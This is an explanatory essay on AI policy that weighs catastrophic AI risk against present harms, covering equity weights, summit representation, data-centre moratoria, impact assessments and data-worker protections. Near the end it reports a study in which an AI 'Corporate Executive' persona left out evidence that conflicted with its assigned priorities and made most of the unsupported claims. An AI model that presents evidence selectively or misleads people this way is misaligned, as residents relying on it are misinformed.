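Britain's AI Safety Institute looks at first like a clear case of catastrophic risk crowding out work on present harms. In 2023 the UK government promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would explore all risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of control over AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

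The technology secretary told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, giving the £465,000 grant scheme as his first example (Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned".

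However, it is not obvious that fear of extinction pushed bias off the renamed institute's agenda. Its stated priorities were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, the last two of which already hurt many people. The government had also started to talk more about national security and economic growth. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Khlaaf (2025) worries that superficial tests will clear unsafe systems for military use, and does not mention bias.

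In the United States, work on catastrophic risk and work on present harms lost federal support together, which suggests that they are not mainly rivals. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the largest models to report safety tests and directed agencies to guard against discrimination. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. That March, *Wired* reported that new instructions to the US AI Safety Institute's research partners had dropped both the terms "AI safety" and "AI fairness".

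### Who would suffer most in a catastrophe

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price asks why people shouldn't care about both catastrophic risks and present harms. Defenders of work on catastrophic risk can go further and argue that such work mostly protects the poor.

Pandemics are the best example of a catastrophic risk that falls hardest on poor people. Using death records from the influenza of 1918–1920, Christopher Murray and colleagues estimated that a similar virus would have killed about 62 million people in 2004, 96 percent of them in developing countries. Covid-19 also hit poor people harder within rich countries. From March to May 2020, the death rate in the most deprived parts of England was more than twice that in the least deprived. If an attack with an AI-designed virus is at all likely, a safeguard that prevents it could therefore do more for people in poor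 countries than most laws on discrimination.

Attacks on infrastructure would probably follow the same pattern. A wealthy household can run a generator or leave town, while a poor one may lose the food in its fridge and a week's wages. J. P. Carvallo and colleagues estimated that during the Texas blackouts of February 2021, which were not caused by an attack, areas with a high share of minority residents were more than four times as likely to lose power as mostly white areas.

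This argument does not extend to extinction, which would kill everyone. It also assumes that the protection reaches poor people. In early 2022, when most people in rich countries had been vaccinated against Covid-19, only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Preventing a pandemic protects everyone without anyone having to distribute anything, but preparing to respond to one may mainly protect those who can pay.

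Another argument for the priority of catastrophe is the number of lives. Suppose a programme reduces the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 60 million people by one in 10,000. On average it saves

60,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 6,000 lives a year

The programme would save more lives than removing the Southaven turbines, which cause an estimated 4.4 deaths a year, if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than about one in 14 million. On this reasoning, even an unlikely catastrophe can justify spending a great deal of money on prevention.

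The weakness is that nobody can measure a reduction in risk of one in 14 million, or even one in 10,000. A programme meant to lower the risk might achieve nothing, or make things worse by publishing research that helps a weapon-maker. By contrast, the effect of a catalyst on a turbine's exhaust is known fairly well. Comparing the numbers also does not settle complaints about procedure. Residents of south Memphis had no say over the turbines, which would be unfair to them even if the same money could save more people elsewhere.

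### Catastrophe by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) rejects the sharp division between present harms and catastrophic risk. The usual scenario is a decisive catastrophe, in which one extremely capable system escapes control and quickly destroys or cripples humanity. She adds an accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

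Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made people distrust all news, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of earlier jobs, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots begin, and countries cannot coordinate a response because few people believe any government. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier harms could have ended civilisation on its own, but each made the others harder to contain.

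Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had made the related argument in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that AI's present harms can make other existential risks worse. If this is right, protecting people from surveillance or manipulation is also work on catastrophic risk. Kasirzadeh wants regulators in different sectors to share data on how harms combine, and she also wants central oversight of the most advanced systems. A law that counts only the damage from a single incident would miss most of the harms she describes.

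One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed. Those connections explain how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. Societies also correct some of their failures. The Dutch childcare scandal brought down a government, and voters elected a new parliament two months later. Kasirzadeh presents her scenario as a thought experiment, gives no probability for it, and calls for simulations to test it.

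The theory also gives less support to communities with little power than it first seems to. Under the theory, a present harm matters more if it could destabilise society. Mass unemployment could, but asthma in south Memphis probably could not, because the people who suffer from it have little effect on anyone else's security. The case for addressing their asthma therefore has to rest on the harm it does to them.

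### Weighing both with equity weights

A government with a limited budget needs some way to compare harms. Cost-benefit analysis normally counts a dollar lost by a poor person the same as a dollar lost by a rich one. An equity weight makes a dollar of loss count for more when a poorer person bears it:

weight = (average income ÷ the person's income)^r

The power r expresses how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable as a person gets richer. If r is 0, every dollar counts the same. If r is 1, losing 1 percent of income is equally bad for everyone. For a person on a third of the average income, with r at 1.4,

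weight = 3^1.4 ≈ 4.7

so a dollar that she loses counts as much as $4.70 lost by someone on the average income.

| Person's income | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third of average | 1 | 3 | 4.7 | 9 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three times average | 1 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The 1.4 comes from the White House budget office's 2023 guidance, which allowed agencies to use such weights and measured incomes against the median. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025. The UK Treasury's guidance uses 1.3.

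Weighting benefits by income can reverse the ranking of two present harms. Suppose a city can afford only one of two projects. Quieter fans at a data centre would be worth $1 million to neighbours on average incomes, and help with electricity bills would be worth $400,000 to households on a third of the average. Without weights, the fans rank first. With r at 1.4, the help with bills counts as about $1.9 million and ranks first instead.

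Giving more weight to poorer people's losses hardly changes comparisons with extinction, because extinction would harm poor people as well. Imagine a population in which half the people earn a third of the average income and the other half earn five-thirds. An equal dollar loss for everyone has an average weight of 2.6, while the same loss for the poorer half alone has a weight of 4.7. Weighting therefore makes harm to the poorer half count only 1.8 times as much, relative to a universal disaster, as it would without weighting. Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction range from well below 0.1 percent to above 90 percent. That disagreement affects the comparison far more, as does the decision whether to count people who have not been born.

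In 1978 Arnold Harberger argued that high equity weights would justify great waste. At a weight of 4.7, a project passes even if it takes a dollar from someone on an average income and delivers only 22 cents to a poorer person. Many economists would rather choose the most efficient projects and help poor people through taxes and benefits. This is sensible where the benefits reach them, but people near a data centre seldom receive compensation for its noise. Critics also say that r is a moral choice presented as a technical number.

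Income weights miss other kinds of disadvantage too. Northwood Manor, the Black middle-class neighbourhood in Bullard's Houston lawsuit, would have received little or no extra weight. The weights are also meant for money, not lives. The Southaven study valued every death at about $11 million, and multiplying that by an income weight would treat a poor person's life as worth more than a rich person's.

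A decision-maker could still use the method within limits. They should first check whether two projects compete for the same money, since a budget for testing models usually cannot pay for scrubbing turbine exhaust. Equity weights help rank present harms, but for catastrophes it is better to calculate results over a wide range of probabilities and see which decisions remain sound across most of them. Some protections, such as a hearing or a legal limit on pollution, should not depend on the calculation.

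### Who sits at the table

These choices about weights and probabilities depend on who makes them, and governments have made some of the most visible at a series of summits. Britain invited only about 100 people to the first summit, at Bletchley Park, and blamed the size of the venue, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. The guests did include some critics, such as the AI Now Institute, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the closing declaration.

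| Summit | Main emphasis | Representation |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, November 2023 | Risks of frontier models | 28 countries and the EU signed the declaration |
| South Korea, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 10 countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, none from Africa or Latin America |
| France, February 2025 | Public benefit, jobs and the environment | More than 1,000 participants, with India as co-chair |
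| India, February 2026 | "People, planet and progress" | The first of the four in a developing country |

Over time the agenda of the AI summits moved towards the subjects the unions had wanted in 2023, which counts against the idea that concern about catastrophe keeps displacing other issues. People worried about catastrophe were unhappy with the change. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", the same words the unions had used about Bletchley.

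A summit can grow larger without giving affected people more influence. Sixteen companies made safety commitments at the Korean summit, but data workers had no comparable role in setting them. The AI Now Institute complains of "nominal seats at the table" offered too late to change a decision.

Expert panels have a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the Bletchley summit commissioned, lists 19 reviewers from civil society and 14 from industry. They include the Indigenous-led Australian organisation Old Ways, New; the Certa Foundation from Rwanda; and the South African company Lelapa AI. None of the reviewers listed is a trade union or an organisation of data workers or benefit claimants. The informal reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include Roel Dobbe and Daniel Susser, who have written on environmental-justice audits and on recognition.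 Their expertise in injustice is useful, but it is not the same as having to live with the result.

The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI with 40 members, no more than two of any one nationality. This should improve the balance between countries more than the balance within them, because a professor from Nairobi may know no more about moderating violent videos than one from London.

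Wider membership might also change which risks get priority. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risk deserves attention but questions why it should rank highest. It cites online misinformation in Kenya, which was already a serious problem before today's chatbots.

### Alliance and conflict in 2026

The two camps drew closer in some respects in 2026, often through opposition to the same companies. Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-standing defender of workers, warned in a February speech that superintelligent AI might threaten humanity. He soon met Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose latest book argues that building such a system would kill everyone. Scherer reports that both men support a moratorium on building data centres. In September, Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) treated job losses and security dangers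 as parts of one problem, the concentrated power of the AI industry.

Some organisations and people are concerned with both present harms and catastrophic risk. Encode, which criticised Anthropic's draft bill, began in 2020 as a student campaign against biased algorithms in criminal justice. Alondra Nelson, who led work on AI and civil rights in the Biden White House, has said since 2023 that present harms and uncertain future hazards both need urgent attention, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

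There is still plenty of distrust. Scherer thinks Sanders has accepted the industry's story about AI, and that critics should reject claims of an imminent transformation. His argument depends on AI being much less capable than its makers say, a claim that became harder to defend during 2026. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues instead that people on the left who dismiss advanced AI give up the chance to influence it. Bracy complains that AI safety groups "save their harshest critiques for us".

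Even people who agree on a moratorium can want different things from it. If a data centre moves to another county, its original neighbours get everything they asked for, but someone who wants to slow AI down gains little. Vasundhara Kaul and Daniel Schiff, who found more data centres in US counties with larger non-white populations, discuss the risk of moving data centres elsewhere with Grossmann (2026) in *Data center expansion and the AI backlash*. They think the backlash could lead to better regulation, but warn that powerful people tend to pass harms on to those who cannot object.

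## Tools that give affected people a say, and how well they work

Residents, benefit claimants and data workers have several tools for objecting when someone passes a harm on to them. Most let people comment on or delay a decision, but very few let them block one.

### Public hearings

At a public hearing, residents usually speak for a few minutes each before elected officials vote on a project, and the officials can approve it however many people object. Some projects never reach a hearing. Until June 2026, developers could build data centres in many parts of Charlotte, North Carolina, even next to homes, without asking the city or its residents, according to Axios' *City of Charlotte bans new data center construction for 150 days* (2026).

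The legal rules for a hearing can matter more than what people say at it. In December 2023, supervisors in Prince William County, Virginia, approved a large data-centre project after a 27-hour meeting. A homeowners' association and a battlefield preservation group sued because the county had not advertised the hearing properly. Tom's Hardware reports that a judge voided the approval in August 2025, an appeals court agreed in March 2026, and the county then gave up. A neighbourhood that could not pay for two years of litigation would probably have had to accept the original vote.

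### Moratoria

A moratorium is a temporary halt to new approvals that gives a local government time to write rules. North Carolina law requires the government to explain the problem, say why other remedies would not solve it, set an end date and publish a schedule of what it will do in the meantime. Dozens of the state's local governments adopted one in the six months to June 2026, according to *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments* (Thomae, 2026). *Durham County joins a growing list of areas* (WFAE, 2026) lists end dates for several.

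| | Adopted | Length | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange County | April 2026 | 12 months | April 2027 |
| Charlotte | June 2026 | 150 days, then about a year more | By October 2027 |
| Durham County | August 2026 | 9 months | May 2027 |
| Raleigh | October 2026 | 6 months | April 2027 |

Some of these pauses are limited in scope. Durham County's pause exempts data centres under 100,000 square feet that recirculate their cooling water and have no diesel generators. The only commissioner who voted against it did so because she wanted it to cover small sites too. Another commissioner doubted that the county could enforce a limit on electricity use, since it has no powers in that area.

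Charlotte's pause had almost no effect on the projects already under way. Slides that the City of Charlotte (2026) prepared a week before the vote list four of them: two hyperscale sites (one of 300 to 500 megawatts and one of 400), a 12-megawatt co-location centre and a 3-megawatt site. The pause applied only to the smallest, because state law protects projects that already have certain approvals or complete applications. It therefore stopped less than half a percent of the four projects' planned capacity.

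In October the Charlotte City Council voted unanimously to extend its pause on new data centre developments. Council members were waiting for the state legislature, which was considering a two-year moratorium and might change what cities can regulate. Some also passed on complaints from labour unions that union members were losing work because of the pause, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026). In Raleigh, community groups asked for a 32-month pause and got six months, according to Rivadeneira's *Concejo Municipal de Raleigh frena por seis meses un proyecto* (2026).

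All four pauses are still running, so it is too early to know whether they will produce better rules. In DeKalb County, Georgia, commissioners rejected proposed rules in June after residents called for stronger ones. The county cannot process new applications until the end of March 2027, and companies are suing it over the delay, Capital B reports. Chatham County, North Carolina, also faces a lawsuit over its moratorium.

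### Whether a refusal moves the project elsewhere

In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously not to annex the 290-acre site of Project Blue, a proposed data centre. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, wanted the site inside the city so that it could use Tucson's water. But Pima County had already approved the rezoning and the sale of the land, so Beale went ahead under the county's authority.

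The refusal changed the project but did not stop it. Beale switched from water cooling to a closed-loop air-cooled system, and Amazon, the expected operator, withdrew (Axios, *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County*, 2025). Construction is now under way, and the first phase could be complete by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*, 2026). The owner of the project's wells has permits to pump about 31 million gallons of groundwater a year. The original design would have needed about 285 million gallons, roughly nine times as much.

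Tucson gave up a deal that included $100 million to expand the city's reclaimed-water system, according to New Project Media's *ZONING*. Council member Nikki Lee warned that a refusal "removes us from the process entirely". The result still looks like a partial win for people worried about water, but those worried about electricity or generator exhaust gained much less.

Google responded to strict data center rules in Linn County, Iowa, by trying to move its site into another jurisdiction. The county had spent seven months writing an ordinance in consultation with the company, which was to pay $500,000 for a regional water study. Supervisors approved the ordinance on February 18, 2026. Eight days later, Google told the county it would ask Palo, a small city nearby, to annex the land (Corridor Business Journal, *Palo approves final reading of data center ordinance*). Annexation would free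 Google from the county's water and economic terms (Inside Climate News, *Google’s Response to an Iowa County’s New Data Center Requirements*). The county then put the water study on hold (Corridor Business Journal, *Google to shift data center plans from rural Linn County to Palo*).

Palo passed its own ordinance in July, and its mayor said the city would not start the annexation itself. Linn County adopted an 18-month moratorium but told its staff to consider an exception for data centres attached to nuclear plants. Google wants to build near Iowa's only nuclear plant (Iowa Public Radio's *Linn County considers exception for Google* (2026)).

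Companies look for a more willing government, but they do not always end up in a poorer or less white place. In Oldham County, Kentucky, a developer that met resistance proposed another site in the same county, according to Louisville Public Media (2025). For Georgia, *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026) reports that wealthier neighbourhoods can often organise quickly and block a project, while poorer and minority ones may be left with the noise and traffic.

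*Beyond PUE* (Sultana and Ahmed, 2026) reports that local opposition contributed to the delay or cancellation of about $156 billion of data-centre projects in 2025. This national total combines delays with cancellations and does not show where the cancelled projects went. To learn whether they moved to communities with less power, researchers would have to follow each one to its next site and compare the residents of the two places.

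### Benefit agreements, racial impact statements and air monitoring

A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises local groups benefits such as jobs, money or pollution monitoring, usually in return for their support. In *The AI Data Center Boom, Redlining’s Long Shadow*, Paudel recommends these agreements for data centres. She says similar agreements that her organisation, the Greenlining Institute, negotiated with banks brought billions of dollars to communities of color.

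Agreements over data centres are too new to judge, but an older agreement in Brooklyn shows what can go wrong. In 2005 the developer of Atlantic Yards, a large complex around a sports arena, signed an agreement that promised affordable homes and an independent monitor. It never hired the monitor. The state later set a deadline of May 2025 for 2,250 affordable homes, with a penalty of $2,000 a month for each missing one. When the deadline passed, 876 were missing. The penalty would have been about $1.75 million a month, but state officials chose not to collect it.

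An agreement is easier to enforce if it sets limits on things outsiders can measure. Data-centre companies often report power usage effectiveness, a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Sultana and Ahmed point out that a site can score very well on this measure while drawing drinking water from a depleted aquifer. They propose regular audits, perhaps every quarter, that also cover water, compliance with regulations and what the company tells local people.

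A racial impact statement forecasts how a proposal would affect different racial groups before officials decide on it. In 2008 Iowa became the first US state to require these statements for criminal-justice bills. A 2015 Associated Press review found that only six of 26 bills forecast to harm minorities disproportionately had passed, and that the other bills were nearly twice as likely to pass. This is encouraging, though the bills forecast to do harm may have been less popular for other reasons.

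Most impact statements only inform a decision. New Jersey's 2020 environmental justice law is stronger because it requires the state to refuse a permit for a new facility that would add to an already disproportionate burden on a poor or minority neighbourhood, unless the facility serves a compelling public interest there. The law covers only certain types of facility. Data centres are not among them, but one could be covered if its generators made it a major source of air pollution.

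Residents can also collect their own evidence. In Diamond, a Black neighbourhood beside a Shell chemical plant in Norco, Louisiana, people sampled the air with modified plastic buckets. Their results helped a long campaign that ended in 2002, when Shell agreed to buy the homes of everyone who wanted to leave. But the cheap sensors that many households now use measure particles, not nitrogen dioxide, so they could miss the main pollutant that satellites detected around Southaven. Officials may also ignore residents' readings. A 2024 Louisiana law restricts the use of community monitoring data as evidence of a violation unless the monitors meet federal standards.

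### Impact assessments, registers and appeals

One tool for people who face automated decisions is the algorithmic impact assessment, which examines whom a system could harm and how to prevent that harm, ideally before anyone uses the system. Canada requires one for many automated decisions by federal agencies. Officials fill in a questionnaire that scores the system from 0 to 100 percent, and a human must make the final decision if the score is above 50 percent.

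An agency that reports enough safeguards gets 15 percent off its score. A system that starts at 55 percent then falls to

55 × 0.85 ≈ 47 percent

and no longer needs a human to make the final decision. The safeguards may be good ones, but the agency answers the questions about them itself.

Researchers at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, have studied how to do these assessments well. Their paper *Measuring Justice* describes several ways an assessment can become mere paperwork. Companies and officials want a simple checklist that suits many products, but the effects on people are varied and hard to count. Assessors depend on the organisation they are assessing for access to its system. They may consult affected people only after the design is complete. An engineer who learns of a problem may be unable to fix it if her manager has other priorities.

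The institute's example is the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. In the early 1970s, a new law required the US government to prepare an environmental impact statement for it. The statement covered wildlife and ecology but did not fully examine the effects on Inuit life, which Inuit leaders had raised. Officials then used the statement to justify construction. Still, the law gave opponents a way to go to court, which most algorithmic assessments lack. Conservation groups sued and held up the pipeline for more than three years, until Congress cut off further challenges.

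Public registers list the algorithms a government uses and what they are for. They depend on officials to make the entries and keep them accurate. British government departments have had to publish records of their algorithms since 2024. In November of that year, the Guardian reported that none had done so since the rule began, but departments have since published dozens. Entries can also be misleading. Amsterdam's register still described the Smart Check model as fairer than caseworkers after the model had been abandoned. Registers are probably most useful to journalists and lawyers, because a person who has just lost her benefits is unlikely to search one.

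People affected by an automated tool need to be notified directly. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to tell applicants about certain automated hiring tools and to publish bias audits of those tools. Researchers who checked 391 employers found only 18 audits and 13 notices. They could not tell how many employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its tool.

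Even people who know about a decision seldom appeal. In 2023 private insurers in Medicare, the US health programme for older people, refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. The health-policy organisation KFF found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the refusals and won at least partly in 81.7 percent of those appeals. The share of refusals that appeals overturned was therefore

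0.117 × 0.817 ≈ 9.6 percent

Humans made many of these refusals, and people with the strongest cases may have been the most likely to appeal. But judging by the figures, a right of appeal can leave many errors uncorrected even when most appeals succeed.

Appeals can achieve more when people bring them together. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When some of their budgets fell, the state refused to reveal the formula. Those affected sued as a group with help from the American Civil Liberties Union. A federal court made the state disclose the formula, and in 2016 a judge held that the method was so unreliable that it violated their constitutional rights. The ruling covered about 4,000 people, most of whom could not have analysed the formula on their own.

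### Unions, ratings and laws for data workers

Data workers can gain power by organising, but the company that buys their work may end the contract. In 2023, US workers who trained Google's AI through the contractor Appen won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour with support from the Alphabet Workers Union. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* reports that Google ended the contract the next year. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would use other suppliers. Google had provided about 30 percent of Appen's revenue, and Appen cut at least 100 direct employees. Silva could not find out how many freelance workers lost work.

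Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, scores companies out of ten, with up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. Silva identified at least 30 companies that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fairwork had rated four of them, and all scored below five. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, one protected workers' freedom to organise, and none guaranteed a living wage. Appen says it has since raised its rates to at least the local minimum wage, and Scale AI calls parts of the evaluation subjective.

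A bad rating does little harm to a company if its customers ignore the rating. Silva found that Amazon screens the data-work suppliers in its online marketplace for security and checks that their employees sign secrecy agreements, but found no sign that it checks working conditions. Governments that buy AI could require a minimum score in their contracts.

Former moderators used the right to their own data to recover their contracts from Sama and Teleperformance. Workers can also use this right to find out how software manages them. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court ordered the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to give drivers information about automated decisions, including some dismissals. The information helps workers challenge a decision but does not by itself raise their pay. A newer EU law on platform work, which member states had to adopt by December 2, 2026, requires human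 review of important automated decisions. It protects only people who work in the EU, so it will not help a freelance labeller in Nairobi.

From July 2029, the EU's supply chain directive will require companies to accept complaints and act on any labour abuses they find among their suppliers, which could help their suppliers' workers. After amendments that became law in early 2026, the directive covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover in the EU. The amendments also capped fines at 3 percent of worldwide turnover and removed a common EU rule on when victims can sue for damages, so a worker's chance of compensation will depend more on each country's law.

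### An experiment with a map, a chatbot and two personas

People need to understand the evidence before they can use any of these tools. In a November 2026 study in *EJAI*, Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues tested whether AI could help residents prepare for a public meeting about a data centre. Fifteen volunteers played residents of three counties in North Carolina and Virginia. They spent eight minutes with each of three tools, in varying order, and then wrote a recommendation and a question for officials.

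The first tool was a map with documents and residents' testimony. The second added a chatbot that cited its sources. The third, EJAI, also pointed out missing evidence and had two AI personas, an Environmental Advocate and a Corporate Executive, argue over the same evidence.

The AI was most useful for explaining things. People who had only the map got stuck on zoning abbreviations and terms such as "particulate matter". Source labels also made some participants more careful, and one doubted a claim about jobs because the evidence came mainly from Google. The researchers counted 21 times when participants checked a claim with EJAI, compared with 12 with the chatbot and 5 with the map. Many participants recommended a delay or asked for conditions, such as disclosure of water use.

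Some participants trusted the map's figures because they looked official, although the figures covered whole counties and gave no information about the proposed site. One took agreement between the personas as a sign that a claim was true, but both personas used the same model and the same documents. In a separate test without users, the Corporate Executive persona left out evidence that conflicted with its assigned priorities. It also produced 14 of the personas' 20 unsupported claims, including one that data centres used recycled water for cooling. Participants also drew on local testimony less often with EJAI than with either of the other tools.

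The study is too small to show which tool is best. If 10 of 15 people preferred one, the true share among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 38 to 88 percent. All participants spoke fluent English, none faced a real data centre, and nobody measured whether their recommendations were sound. EJAI also gave people more AI claims to check, which may explain part of the increase in checking. It ran on GPT-4o mini, an old, small model, so a newer one might invent less. A better model alone would not correct the imbalance in the documents, which included 77 corporate reports and disclosures but only 44 public comments.

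### Time, vetoes and borders

Taking part requires time, and people with little money often have the least to spare. Charlotte planned seven meetings for the task force that would recommend its new rules, according to City of Charlotte's *City Outlines Data Center Engagement Opportunities for Community* (2026). If each takes three hours with travel, a member who gives up shifts at $15 an hour loses $315, before any childcare. A list of participants by the City of Charlotte (2026) includes neighbourhood leaders and residents, but also a vice-president of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, whose job includes such meetings. Data & Society notes that officials and researchers also tend to consult the same civil-rights groups repeatedly. Paying participants and providing childcare would help, and would cost little compared with a data centre.

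Consultation can also make a decision look more legitimate without changing it. A consultation that asks only how to build a data centre gives residents no way to register opposition to building it at all. When the NAACP and a university research centre surveyed nearly 100 residents of Prince George's County, Maryland, the largest group opposed data centres in their community even if the developers dealt with some of their concerns, according to Mendoza in *A Review of Recent Reports on Data Centers*.

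A veto would give residents real power, but if only some communities have one, it can hurt the others, as when Chatham County's refusal left Warren County with a toxic landfill. If every community had a veto, residents could block things their neighbours need, such as power lines or clean-up sites. A fairer arrangement might combine local vetoes with pollution limits that apply everywhere, so that developers gain less by moving.

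Local victories also cannot stop costs that cross a border. Residents of Prince George's County pay more for electricity partly because of the data centres in neighbouring Virginia, which uses the same regional grid. One supporter of national rules, quoted by Spotlight PA (2026), says the grid operates across jurisdictions. David Lapp, who represents Maryland's household customers, thinks county moratoria are still worthwhile because they give the state time to protect people from higher bills. Maryland can change what its own data centres pay, but not what those in Virginia pay.
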